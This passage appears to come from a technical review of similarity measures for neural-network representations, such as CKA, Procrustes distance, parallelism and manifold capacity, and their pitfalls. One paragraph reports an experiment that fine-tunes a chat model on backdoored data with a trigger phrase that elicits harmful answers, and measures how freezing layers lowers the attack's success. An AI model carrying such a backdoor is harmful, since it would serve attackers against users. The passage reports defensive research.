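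### Where fine-tuning changes representations

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, applied both scores to 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models with about 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers, the standard design for language models. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text step by step. The models trained on Wikipedia sentences with four or five different objectives:

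- predicting words, as in their original pretraining
- restoring missing stretches of text
- SimCSE, which pulls together the representations of two noisy versions of a sentence and pushes different sentences apart
- Barlow Twins, which makes each feature agree across two noisy versions of a sentence and keeps different features uncorrelated
- for two of the BERT models only, judging whether one sentence follows another

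For each run, Billa fed the model 290 mathematical and relational test items before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the activations over each item's tokens. The measurements covered seven depths: 10%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100% of the way through the layers. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven Procrustes distances is positive if the change tends to increase towards the output.

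The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with standard training. The exception, a run of the code model CodeGen with Barlow Twins, had a slope of −0.03. The runs covered 38 pairs of model and objective, each trained under five settings. Two of these settings account for some of the agreement, because one froze the lower half of the layers and the other gave lower layers smaller learning rates. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs where every layer had the same learning rate.

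The slope can be positive even when the last layer didn't change most. In Pythia-160m trained with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at 10% depth, between 0.98 and 1.18 from 25% to 90%, and 0.57 at the last layer. The low value at 10% depth was enough to make the slope positive, at 0.42.

How concentrated the change appears also depends on which of the two scores is used. Billa reports that the last layer accounts for 98% to 100% of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT, compared with 41% in BERT-base and 47% in Pythia. These shares use 1 − CKA, which makes small changes look smaller. The table gives both scores for OPT-125m after further training on word prediction.

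| Depth | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.278 |
| 1 − CKA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.081 |

The last layer accounts for all of the change measured by CKA and 56% of the change measured by Procrustes distance. The change in Procrustes distance grows steadily through the earlier layers.

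Billa also tested whether the layers that changed most were the best ones to train. Each version of the test used small trainable add-ons called adapters, with the same total number of trainable weights. In BERT-base, putting adapters in the layers that had changed most gave a word-prediction loss of 2.440, compared with 2.305 for random layers and 2.257 for every layer. In Mamba, the layers that had changed most beat random ones in five of six comparisons. How much a layer's representation changes therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful the layer is to train.

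### Equalizing the weight changes

Later layers might change more simply because training moves their weights further. To test this, Billa repeated 20 of the runs with an "equal-step" control. After each step of the optimizer, the control rescales every layer's update to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights:

new ΔW_ℓ = 0.001 × (‖W_ℓ‖ / ‖ΔW_ℓ‖) × ΔW_ℓ.

If a layer's weights have norm 50, its update always has norm 0.05 after rescaling. An update that originally had norm 0.2 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one that had norm 0.01 grows fivefold. The direction of the update stays the same.

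The table gives the Procrustes slopes under standard training and then under the control.

| Model | Word prediction | Restoring text | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
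| Pythia-160m | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

BERT, OPT and GPT-2 have sequential blocks, in which the attention part passes its output to the feedforward part. These models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. Pythia and CodeGen have parallel blocks, in which both parts receive the same input. Their slopes turned negative with the SimCSE and Barlow Twins objectives, and only CodeGen kept a clearly positive slope on the other two objectives.

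Larger models reversed this result, so it does not reflect a general difference between the two kinds of block. On word prediction, OPT's slope under the control exceeded Pythia's by 0.296 at the small size. At the larger size, Pythia's slope was higher by 0.166 (0.265 for Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.099 for OPT with 1.3 billion). With one run per model and only two sizes, we can't tell whether this change with size is a trend.

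Even a positive slope under the control doesn't show that later layers learn more, because each layer's representation also includes changes passed on from the layers before it. If ten layers each add an independent change of size 0.1, the accumulated change is 0.1 after the first layer and √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32, after the tenth. One might therefore expect a positive slope even if every layer contributed equally.

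The control also changed the models much more than ordinary training did. Billa chose the 0.1% setting to keep the total change comparable, but in Pythia-160m on word prediction, the distance at 40% depth went from 0.09 to 0.96. In OPT-125m with SimCSE, the first six distances were at most 0.06 under standard training and between 1.12 and 1.19 under the control. Distances this close to the maximum of 1.41 leave little room for a slope. Billa suggests that SimCSE and Barlow Twins give early layers almost no gradient in models that read text from left to right, and that the control amplifies this tiny gradient into large, noisy updates. If so, the negative slopes are weak evidence of which layers normally learn from these objectives.

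Billa lists several other limits. The control equalizes how far the weights move but not how much each movement affects the output. Only two of the five models had parallel blocks, and those two also differ from the others in training data and other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of block type. The objectives did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, two common forms of post-training. All the fine-tuning data came from Wikipedia.

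### How the scores can mislead

A low CKA doesn't necessarily mean that the network computes something different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived what happens when some of the inputs' representations move a long way in one direction while the rest stay where they are. In the extreme case, only one of n inputs moves. If its original activation vector had typical length, CKA falls towards about

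√D / n,

where D is the effective number of directions along which the original representations vary. With 10,000 inputs and D = 100, CKA drops to about 0.001, although 9,999 of the representations are the same as before. The next layer can ignore the shift entirely if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the movement.

Whole classes can also move apart without affecting a classifier. Davari and colleagues proved that if a flat boundary separates two groups, one group can move away from the other and the same boundary will still separate them with the same margin. CKA usually becomes very small as the shift grows. They also devised an optimization procedure that raised or lowered CKA in real networks with little effect on the networks' behavior.

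*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives an extreme case of this, in which pairs of networks compute exactly the same function while their CKA tends to zero. Random activity that later layers ignore can also lower CKA without changing the function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates that adding strong noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce CKA to about √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of directions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With k = 2 and P = 200, CKA can fall to about 0.1 or less.

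Conversely, CKA can stay high even when a representation has changed in ways that matter. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-variance directions from a representation. CKA barely changed, even when a probe's accuracy fell significantly.

Billa used Procrustes distance alongside CKA partly because of these problems, and the two gave slopes of the same sign in every main run. But Procrustes distance is also sensitive to outliers, so this agreement doesn't rule out their influence. In the example with 10,000 inputs, moving one input far enough raises the distance to about 1.407, almost its maximum. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing both scores.

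### Small samples and chance similarity

With too few inputs, even unrelated representations can have high CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA expected by chance grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For two unrelated random representations that vary equally in d directions, CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 290 inputs and 768 neurons, as in Billa's measurements of BERT-base, CKA would be about 0.73.

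Real representations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller. Some of Billa's CKA scores were below 0.1, which would hardly be possible with a chance level of 0.73. But the effective number of directions can differ between layers, so the chance level can differ too, even if every layer has the same number of neurons. Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes distance has a similar bias.

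They correct for this by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that each input's representation is paired with that of another input chosen at random. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that arise by chance. They set a threshold near the top of that range, count any score below it as zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If the threshold is 0.7 and the rescaling is linear, a raw score of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33.

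Earlier studies had found that the representations of different models become more alike as the models grow. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, this trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar scores, but it persisted for agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours. The chance level for that measure is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, so it doesn't depend on the width of the layer.

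Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance level further, since a deeper network has more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search on each shuffled version. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that this correction can reverse a trend with model size, because it may subtract a different amount for each model. Comparing each layer only with its own version from before training avoids the search.

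Using more inputs also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models settled at about 10,000 images, far more than 290. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) instead corrects the formula, replacing the quantities inside CKA with unbiased estimates so that the score doesn't depend on the batch size. The ratio of these estimates still has some bias, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026). That paper also finds that scores like CKA, which divide by the size of the representations, need more samples than a distance that doesn't.

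### Testing the similarity measures

To find out which measures are reliable, researchers need cases where they know from other evidence how different two networks are. The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) provides such cases. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses it to compare new measures with 24 existing ones across 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Each network has ten versions trained from different random starts, which makes 45 pairs. A good measure should rank these pairs in the same order as their differences in accuracy or outputs. The paper reports that how well the measures perform depends heavily on the task, so no single measure is a safe default.

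*ReSi* normally uses the last hidden layer, so it doesn't test whether a measure can find the layer that changed. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) comes closer by using the resetting experiments on single layers. Linear CKA could distinguish a layer returned to its initial weights from one given new random weights. But it predicted the damaged network's test accuracy less well than two other measures, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. CKA can therefore detect that a layer has changed, but it is a weaker guide than those two measures to how much the change matters.

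### Change in the last layer and the low-rank measure

The "similarity to the initial kernel" is the CKA between one layer's representations before and after training, usually for the last hidden layer. The kernel is the table of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. A low similarity is supposed to indicate rich training, but it fell to 0.20 in Nam and colleagues' weight decay experiment even though the network learned nothing.

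This is surprising at first, because CKA ignores uniform shrinking. The biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, may be the reason. If all weights and biases shrink by the same factor, the signal from the image shrinks again at every layer, but each layer's bias shrinks only once. The biases then increasingly determine which ReLU neurons are on, so the layer's feature relations change even though the network has learned nothing.

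Nam and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't refer to the initial weights. It relies on the tendency of rich training to leave the last hidden layer with only as many strong directions as the output needs, about one per class. Their low-rank measure is

D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, T_MP),

where T is the kernel of the last hidden layer and T_MP is the kernel of an ideal layer. The ideal layer contains only the directions that the network's outputs use, all equally strong. A score of 0 is the richest possible.

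Suppose the output uses 10 directions and the hidden layer varies equally along m directions that include those 10. CKA is then √(10/m), so D_LR is 0 when m = 10, 0.5 when m = 40, and 0.9 when m = 1,000. Because the measure uses the network's own outputs rather than the correct labels, a network can score as rich while giving wrong answers.

In the weight decay experiment, D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating that training was not rich. Nam and colleagues also divided the MNIST labels by different constants. Dividing by a larger constant should make training lazier.

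| Labels divided by | Test accuracy | Similarity to initial kernel | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.7% | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.041 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 88.3% | 0.052 | 0.56 |

D_LR rose as expected, while the similarity to the initial kernel stayed low and followed no clear order.

The label-encoded MNIST experiment, in which the codes in the images were correct only during training, shows that rich learning can produce features of little use. The fully trained network had a D_LR of 0.0087, close to the richest possible, but its test accuracy was only 10.0%. The network with only its last layer trained had a D_LR of 0.63 and a test accuracy of 74.4%. The ten strongest features of the fully trained network dominated its output but were irrelevant to recognizing the digits.

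The measure works for the last hidden layer because only a linear step separates that layer from the output. If the output uses a direction, the layer's activations must vary along it. More nonlinear steps follow the earlier layers, so those layers can contain all the information needed to compute the output without resembling it. Suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1 independently, and the correct output is their product. The product is uncorrelated with either neuron, so the CKA between this layer and the output is 0 and D_LR is 1, even though later layers can compute the product perfectly from the two neurons.

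Early layers are also much wider. In the ResNet-18 that Nam and colleagues used, the first measured layer has 65,536 activations and the last has 512, so measuring early layers takes far more computation and is more sensitive to small samples. When they examined the intermediate layers, they found that deeper layers tended to have fewer features and that these were better aligned with the output, but they could not tell lazy training from rich training in those layers. The clearest hint came from a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalization. Its third to sixth layers looked much alike, which suggested to them that training had mainly affected the final layers.

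They also trained a network one layer at a time, attaching a temporary classifier to each layer and freezing the layer once it was trained. The features had already collapsed onto a few directions in the second layer, and later layers hardly improved them. A layer may therefore have few strong directions because a classifier reads directly from it, rather than because it learned more than its neighbours.

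### Comparing neighbouring layers

CKA can also compare different layers of the same trained network. As with any comparison between layers, a low score doesn't show that training caused the difference. Training might also change both layers in the same way, leaving their similarity as high as before.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tested whether such comparisons can predict which layers matter in later fine-tuning. They recorded each layer's representation of the last token in a text and averaged its CKA with the two layers before it and the two after it. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the representation shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. The pattern was similar across datasets.

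Over the first 50 training steps on two datasets, fine-tuning only the five layers with the lowest average CKA reduced the test loss faster than fine-tuning only the five with the highest. The loss came close to that from tuning every layer.

As a second test, they fine-tuned all the layers and then reset groups of five neighbouring layers to their earlier weights. Resetting groups around low-CKA layers increased the loss more, with rank correlations between −0.835 and −0.880 on five datasets. In four other chat or instruction-tuned models, the correlations ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. But in the LLaMA-2-7B base model, which has the same architecture, they were only between −0.31 and 0.15, so the relationship seems to depend on earlier training and not just on the architecture.

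Liu and colleagues also froze the selected layers while training the model on data with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes it give harmful answers. The attack succeeded in 35.0% of cases when every layer could change, 17.7% with the five highest-CKA layers frozen, and 9.0% with the five lowest-CKA layers frozen.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a CKA score alone. But in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the low-CKA layers are in the middle of the model, and the high-CKA layers mostly come later. Zhao and colleagues also got good results from adapting the middle layers of a 7-billion-weight model, without using CKA to choose them. A comparison with five other middle layers would show whether choosing layers by CKA works better than simply tuning middle layers.

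## Testing whether a layer forms new relations between features

CKA and Procrustes distance measure how much a layer's feature relations changed, but not whether the change is related to the task. To test that, researchers decide beforehand which inputs the layer should bring closer together, then check whether training brought them closer.

The XOR ("exclusive or") function is a small example. Its inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its label depends on whether the two signs differ. The inputs are the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label, so no straight line separates the labels. If we scale the inputs to length 1, those with the same label are farther apart (squared distance 4) than neighbouring corners, which have different labels (squared distance 2).

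Suppose these inputs pass through a very wide ReLU layer with random weights, and we scale the activation vectors to length 1 as well. By a standard formula, which Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use in a more general form, two inputs at an angle θ then have representations with the inner product

k(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The value of k is 0.32 for neighbours, which are at 90 degrees, and 0 for opposite corners, which share a label. The squared distance, 2 − 2k, is therefore about 1.36 for neighbours and 2.00 for same-label points. Although the same-label points are still farther apart, a linear classifier can now separate the labels. A neuron with weights (1, 1) is active only for the input (1, 1), and one with weights (−1, −1) only for (−1, −1), so the sum of their outputs is positive only when the two input values have the same sign.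 A wide random layer has many neurons with weights close to these.

Random expansion can therefore produce separability without any learning. But a very wide random layer of this kind cannot reorder the distances between inputs of equal length, because k falls steadily as the angle between them grows. A layer that codes only the label reorders these distances, since it gives same-label inputs the same representation. If same-label points are farther apart than different-label points before the layer and closer together after it, the layer's weights can't be random.

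Training can also change the relations without reordering them. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on XOR, starting from very small weights. Its neurons fell into four types, matching the four inputs. If each type responds to only one input, the four representations are at right angles and every squared distance between them is 2. Points with the same label are then no longer farther apart than points with different labels, but they are not closer together either, so a later layer would have to bring them together.

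### Four ways to measure a relation

One approach is to compare the distances between inputs in a layer with the distances predicted by a hypothesis about what the layer codes. Researchers put the layer's distances for all pairs of inputs in one matrix and the predicted distances in another. If the hypothesis is that the layer codes only the label, the predicted distance is 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 for any other pair. The score is the correlation between the two matrices. In the example, it is −1 for both the inputs and the random layer, and 1 for the layer that codes only the label. CKA makes a similar comparison, but between two layers.

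The participation ratio estimates how many directions a layer's representations vary along:

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th main direction. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is m. The XOR inputs vary equally along two directions, so their ratio is 2. In the random layer a third direction appears, with 0.36 times the variance of the other two, and the ratio rises to 2.62.

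Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used two further measures. The first, the parallelism score, compares coding directions. A coding direction is the difference between the representations of two conditions that differ in the feature of interest. Going from (1, 1) to (1, −1) changes the label and gives one coding direction, and going from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1) gives another. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if changing the label always moves the representation in the same direction. With more conditions, there are several ways to pair them, and Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score.

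Cross-condition generalization measures whether a linear readout works on conditions left out of its training. In the example, a readout trained on (1, 1) and (1, −1) is tested on the other two inputs. This is harder than the usual test, which uses new examples of the training conditions.

| Layer | Squared distance, different labels | Squared distance, same label | Participation ratio | Parallelism for the label | Accuracy on the left-out pair |
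|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0% |
| Wide random ReLU layer | 1.36 | 2.00 | 2.62 | −0.47 | 0% |
| One group of neurons per input | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Undecided |
| Layer that codes only the label | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the last three rows, a linear readout trained on all four inputs separates the labels perfectly, so ordinary accuracy would not distinguish these layers. The participation ratio can also mislead. Researchers often treat a low ratio as a sign of rich training, but here training produced the structure of the layer with one group per input, and that layer has a higher ratio than the random layer.

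### What many readable labels can hide

Bernardi and colleagues developed these tests for recordings from monkeys. The task had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each split is a possible label. If the eight representations lie at random places in a space with enough dimensions, a linear readout can learn all 35 labels. Cross-condition generalization is at chance on average in this case, because the points used to fit a boundary don't predict where the others lie.

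An image network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons was trained to classify the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as greater than 4 or not. In the second hidden layer, a linear readout could learn all 35 labels that split the eight digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two labels the network was trained on generalized across conditions significantly better than expected for randomly placed points.

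The only labels that succeeded were the two used in training. This is stronger evidence than the number of successes, which would prove little by itself because about one label in 35 would be that far above chance by accident. In two-dimensional plots, the pixels showed only accidental similarities, such as between ones and sevens. Groups for the two trained labels appeared in the first hidden layer and became clearer in the second. However, the significance test used randomly placed points as its baseline rather than an untrained network, so it alone doesn't rule out help from the architecture.

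The monkey recordings also show that a readout can identify a label without generalizing across conditions. The monkeys switched between two sets of rules, or contexts, without any cue, so they had to keep track of which one was in force. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before an image appeared, a readout identified the context with an accuracy of about 0.9 and generalized across conditions with an accuracy of about 0.8. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just after the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was again about 0.9, but generalization was at chance.

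Bernardi and colleagues also linked this geometry to behaviour. When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalization for context fell significantly in all three brain areas, while ordinary accuracy did not fall significantly. But the two falls were similar in size. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex they were 0.069 for generalization and 0.063 for ordinary accuracy, and the second estimate was about three times as uncertain. The result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

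A layer can have nearly parallel coding directions for its features and also make arbitrary labels linearly separable. Suppose four conditions, one for each combination of two binary features, form a square. Each feature then has parallel coding directions, but their XOR is not linearly separable. Moving the corners somewhat out of the plane makes every labeling of the four conditions linearly separable and keeps the directions nearly parallel. So even if many arbitrary labels are separable in a layer, that is not evidence against a learned relation.

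### One set of images, two tasks

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems et al., 2022) compares distance matrices in rich and lazy networks. The network had one hidden ReLU layer and received an image of a blob, along with a separate input that specified whether to judge the blob's horizontal or vertical position. Flesch and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.01 for the richest training to 3.0 for the laziest.

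The study tested two main hypotheses about the hidden layer. In the "grid" model, the layer keeps a blob's horizontal and vertical positions in both tasks. In the "orthogonal" model, it keeps only the position that matters for the current task, and the two tasks use directions at right angles. If two blobs differ only in vertical position, by 2 units, the squared distance between their hidden-layer representations is 4 in both tasks under the grid model. Under the orthogonal model, it is 4 in the vertical task and 0 in the horizontal task.

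The grid model fitted the lazy networks best, and the orthogonal model fitted the rich ones best. A third model, in which both tasks share a single direction for the answer, did worse than either. Random weights would produce the lazy result, because a random expansion of the inputs roughly preserves their similarity structure, as the review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains. The lazy networks' input weights stayed close to their initial values, so these networks serve as an approximate untrained baseline. The orthogonal arrangement in the rich networks differs from that baseline.

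The rich networks' hidden layers needed six directions to account for 95% of their variance, and the lazy ones needed nine. The rich networks kept their full accuracy with three directions, and the lazy networks with eight. Rich networks also tolerated more noise in the images, but lazy networks learned up to ten times faster.

ReLU neurons can produce the orthogonal arrangement by switching on in only one task. If a neuron has a positive weight from the input for one task and a negative weight from the input for the other, it can be active in the first task and silent in the second. It then only needs a connection to the position that matters in the first task. In rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden neurons responded in only one of the tasks. Silencing these neurons lowered accuracy to about 70%, while silencing those that responded in both tasks did not lower it.

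Flesch and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in human brains. Participants learned to judge pictures of trees by leaf density in one context and branch density in the other, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 88%. In brain scans, the orthogonal model fitted activity in three frontal and parietal regions, while early visual cortex mainly reflected branch density in both contexts. Participants were scanned only at the end of training, so the results show differences between regions but not whether training formed the arrangement.

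The frontal and parietal regions needed 15 to 19 directions to explain 95% of the variance, compared with nine in early visual cortex, even though rich training should lower the number. Yet the two strongest directions in each region were enough to show a reliable fit to that region's model. The other directions may have been mostly noise, which inflates any count of directions. A distance matrix built from a specific hypothesis is less sensitive to this problem.

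In recordings from two monkeys doing a similar task with colour and motion, the orthogonal model fitted one animal's data best, and a model with a single feature fitted the other's best. Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures for these recordings because they had switched the colour and motion labels.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* gives better evidence of change because it followed learning over time. It measured how strongly neurons distinguished two contexts in one set of stimuli and correlated this with the same measure in another set. The correlation rose from −0.15 (not significant) at the start of learning to 0.37 at the end. By then, a readout trained on one set also worked on the other.

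### XOR on continuous inputs

Real inputs rarely come as four separate points. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) replaced each sign in the XOR task with an angle. The network received the sine and cosine of each angle. An angle counted as positive on one half of the circle and negative on the other, and the label was the XOR of the two signs.

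If the boundary runs through 0 and 180 degrees, the sine alone determines which half of the circle an angle is in. The angles 30 and 150 degrees have the same sine and are in the same half, but the squared distance between them on the circle is 3. The squared distance between 30 and −30 degrees, which are in different halves, is 1. A layer that ignores the cosines changes these squared distances to 0 and 1, which reverses their order. Trained networks did this by giving the cosines weights close to zero.

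To study such relations in detail, Brandon and colleagues measured a layer's metric, which describes how far its representation moves when an angle changes slightly. In trained networks, the first hidden layer stretched the space near the boundaries between halves and compressed it elsewhere. For example, if a neuron computes tanh(3 sin θ), where tanh is a smooth step from −1 to 1, a small change in angle moves its activation about 90 times as far at the boundary as at 60 degrees. The layer thus turns a continuous angle into a nearly two-valued signal.

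In networks with two hidden layers, the first made the angles nearly two-valued, and the network then performed the logical operation. Networks with one hidden layer did both at once and reached similar accuracy, so where a relation forms depends on how many layers the network has.

Brandon and colleagues also left one region of the inputs out of training. A network of 100 hidden neurons with small initial weights (the rich network) gave the right answers there, while a network with large initial weights (the lazy network) did not. The rich network learned to treat angles with equal sines alike, so it could apply what it learned from examples on one side of a half to the other side. It also had a lower participation ratio. The lazy network projected its inputs in nearly random directions, and its dimension depended on the initial weights.

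This result shows that a layer can form new relations between features without constructing a new feature. The sine was already among the inputs, and the layer formed new relations by dropping the cosine. In XOR with four inputs, by contrast, no direction in the input corresponds to the label, so a layer has to construct one. One can distinguish these cases by checking whether a linear readout of the preceding layer already recovers the feature.

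### How training makes coding directions parallel

Yang, Saxe and Latham worked out how parallelism develops during training in a simplified network. The inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), and the question is whether the change from circle to square has the same direction for red objects as for blue ones. Their name for this parallelism is "abstraction", written α. It depends on one ratio:

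α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = λ_SC / λ_S.

Here λ_S measures how strongly the representation varies with shape, and λ_SC how strongly it varies with the XOR of shape and colour. When ν is 0, the shape directions are exactly parallel. In the wide random layer of the first example, ν is 0.36 for each of the two signs, so their parallelism falls from 1 at the input to 0.47.

Low parallelism limits generalization. If a readout learns shape from red objects only, its error rate on blue ones is approximately Φ(−αd/(2σ)), where d is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue objects along the readout's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 4σ, the error is about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0.

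For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues found an exact solution, assuming that the output weights are always the best ones for the current representation. Parallelism ends at

α_∞ = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the targets. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 1/16, it ends at 0.6. If the targets depend on shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the shape directions become exactly parallel, whatever the inputs are like.

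The scale of the initial weights affects how parallelism reaches this final value, but not the value itself. Parallelism rises above its final value and then falls back if it starts below that value and shape is stronger than the XOR in the inputs and targets taken together. With very small initial weights, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time, whereas with very large ones it hardly exceeds its final value. A rich network measured at an ordinary stopping point can therefore look perfectly parallel even though further training would lower the score.

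In deeper linear networks whose layers all grow in step, ν changes by the same factor at every layer, which resembles the equal shares in the law of data separation. If ν is 1 at the input and halves at each of six layers, parallelism rises from 0 to 0.33 in the first layer but only from 0.94 to 0.97 in the last. The first layer's increase is about eleven times as large, although every layer changed ν by the same factor. Comparing layers by the logarithm of ν avoids this problem, because the logarithm changes by the same amount at each layer.

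Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide layers, ReLU and one smooth alternative never increase parallelism above its level just before the nonlinearity. With ReLU, the degree of parallelism also depends more on the inputs. In a symmetric version of the problem, targets with ν_y = 0 guarantee perfect parallelism only if ν_x is at most 1. When ν_x is very large, the shape directions for red and blue objects can be opposite.

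Experiments on real networks agree with several of these predictions. In small residual networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes, with 20 random starts, larger initial weights gave a lower maximum parallelism. Parallelism also rose from layer to layer, and deeper networks ended with higher parallelism.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of nonlinearities in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the representation they measured. Parallelism between English words and their translations, or similar bilingual pairs, improved for all 18 concepts. A readout generalized at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. Researchers comparing layers should therefore record all of them at the same stage, before or after the nonlinearity.

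### Manifold capacity

The measures so far concern chosen pairs of conditions. Manifold capacity summarizes how easily a linear boundary can separate whole classes. The "manifold" of a class is the cloud of its representations, with the gaps between the points filled in. One gives each class a random label of +1 or −1, projects all the clouds onto n random directions, and checks whether a flat boundary through the origin puts every cloud on the correct side. If n* is the smallest n at which this succeeds at least half the time, the capacity of P classes is about

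capacity ≈ P / n*.

Ten classes that need 40 directions have a capacity of 0.25. If each class shrank to a single point and the points were in general position, five directions would be enough, and the capacity would be 2. Repeating the projections takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually calculate a close approximation directly from the point clouds.

Capacity depends mainly on the shape of the clouds:

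capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

The radius R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. Both depend only on the parts of the cloud that matter for placing a boundary. With R = 1 and D = 8, capacity is 0.25. Halving D raises it to 0.5, and halving R instead raises it to 0.63. If D falls to 4 while R grows to 1.5, capacity still rises to 0.36. The ratio of variances used for layerwise class separation would reflect only the larger radius.

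Chou and colleagues tested capacity as a measure of richness. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different output multipliers, as Chizat and colleagues had done, and used 50 test images from each class. In both architectures, richer training raised capacity more. VGG-11 showed the same pattern with weight decay.

In their tests on two-layer networks that had to classify random clouds of points, capacity distinguished the degrees of richness better than relative weight change or two scores that use CKA to compare the network with the labels. When they varied how many directions the input clouds spread in, one of the CKA scores ranked the untrained networks in the wrong order. They also proved that, for a simplified two-layer network, capacity after one gradient step rises with the learning rate and accuracy rises with capacity.

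Radius and dimension show how a network gained its capacity. In the two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both. The richest training first reduced both, then increased the radius again while reducing the dimension further. Among the recurrent networks that had reached equal scores on decision tasks, those with low-rank initial weights ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than the others.

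The same measures help explain why the richest networks did badly on the new classes of CIFAR-100. In VGG-11, the radius of the clouds for those classes had grown, and the directions in which they spread had become more aligned with the centres of other clouds. In ResNet-18, the clouds' dimension had grown instead.

Chou and colleagues also followed VGG-11 through training and described four stages. First, the class clouds became more compact. Second, their centres and directions of spread became more aligned across classes. Third, this alignment fell and the clouds moved apart. Finally, the alignment between centres fell a little further. Accuracy levelled off early, but the relations between classes kept changing. The published curves rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, so they show the order of the stages but not the size of each change.

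Most of these results come from the last hidden layer, so they don't show which layer changed the relations between classes. The capacity measure also assigns random labels to the classes, so it can't show whether a layer learned a particular relation, such as placing cats nearer to dogs than to trucks.

### A layer-by-layer test

To find the layer that formed a relation, researchers first choose the relation and the inputs to test it with. The best inputs share a label but look different, like opposite corners in XOR, because similar-looking inputs with the same label may be close together from the start. The inputs should also not be in the training data, since a network can bring its training examples together by memorizing their labels.

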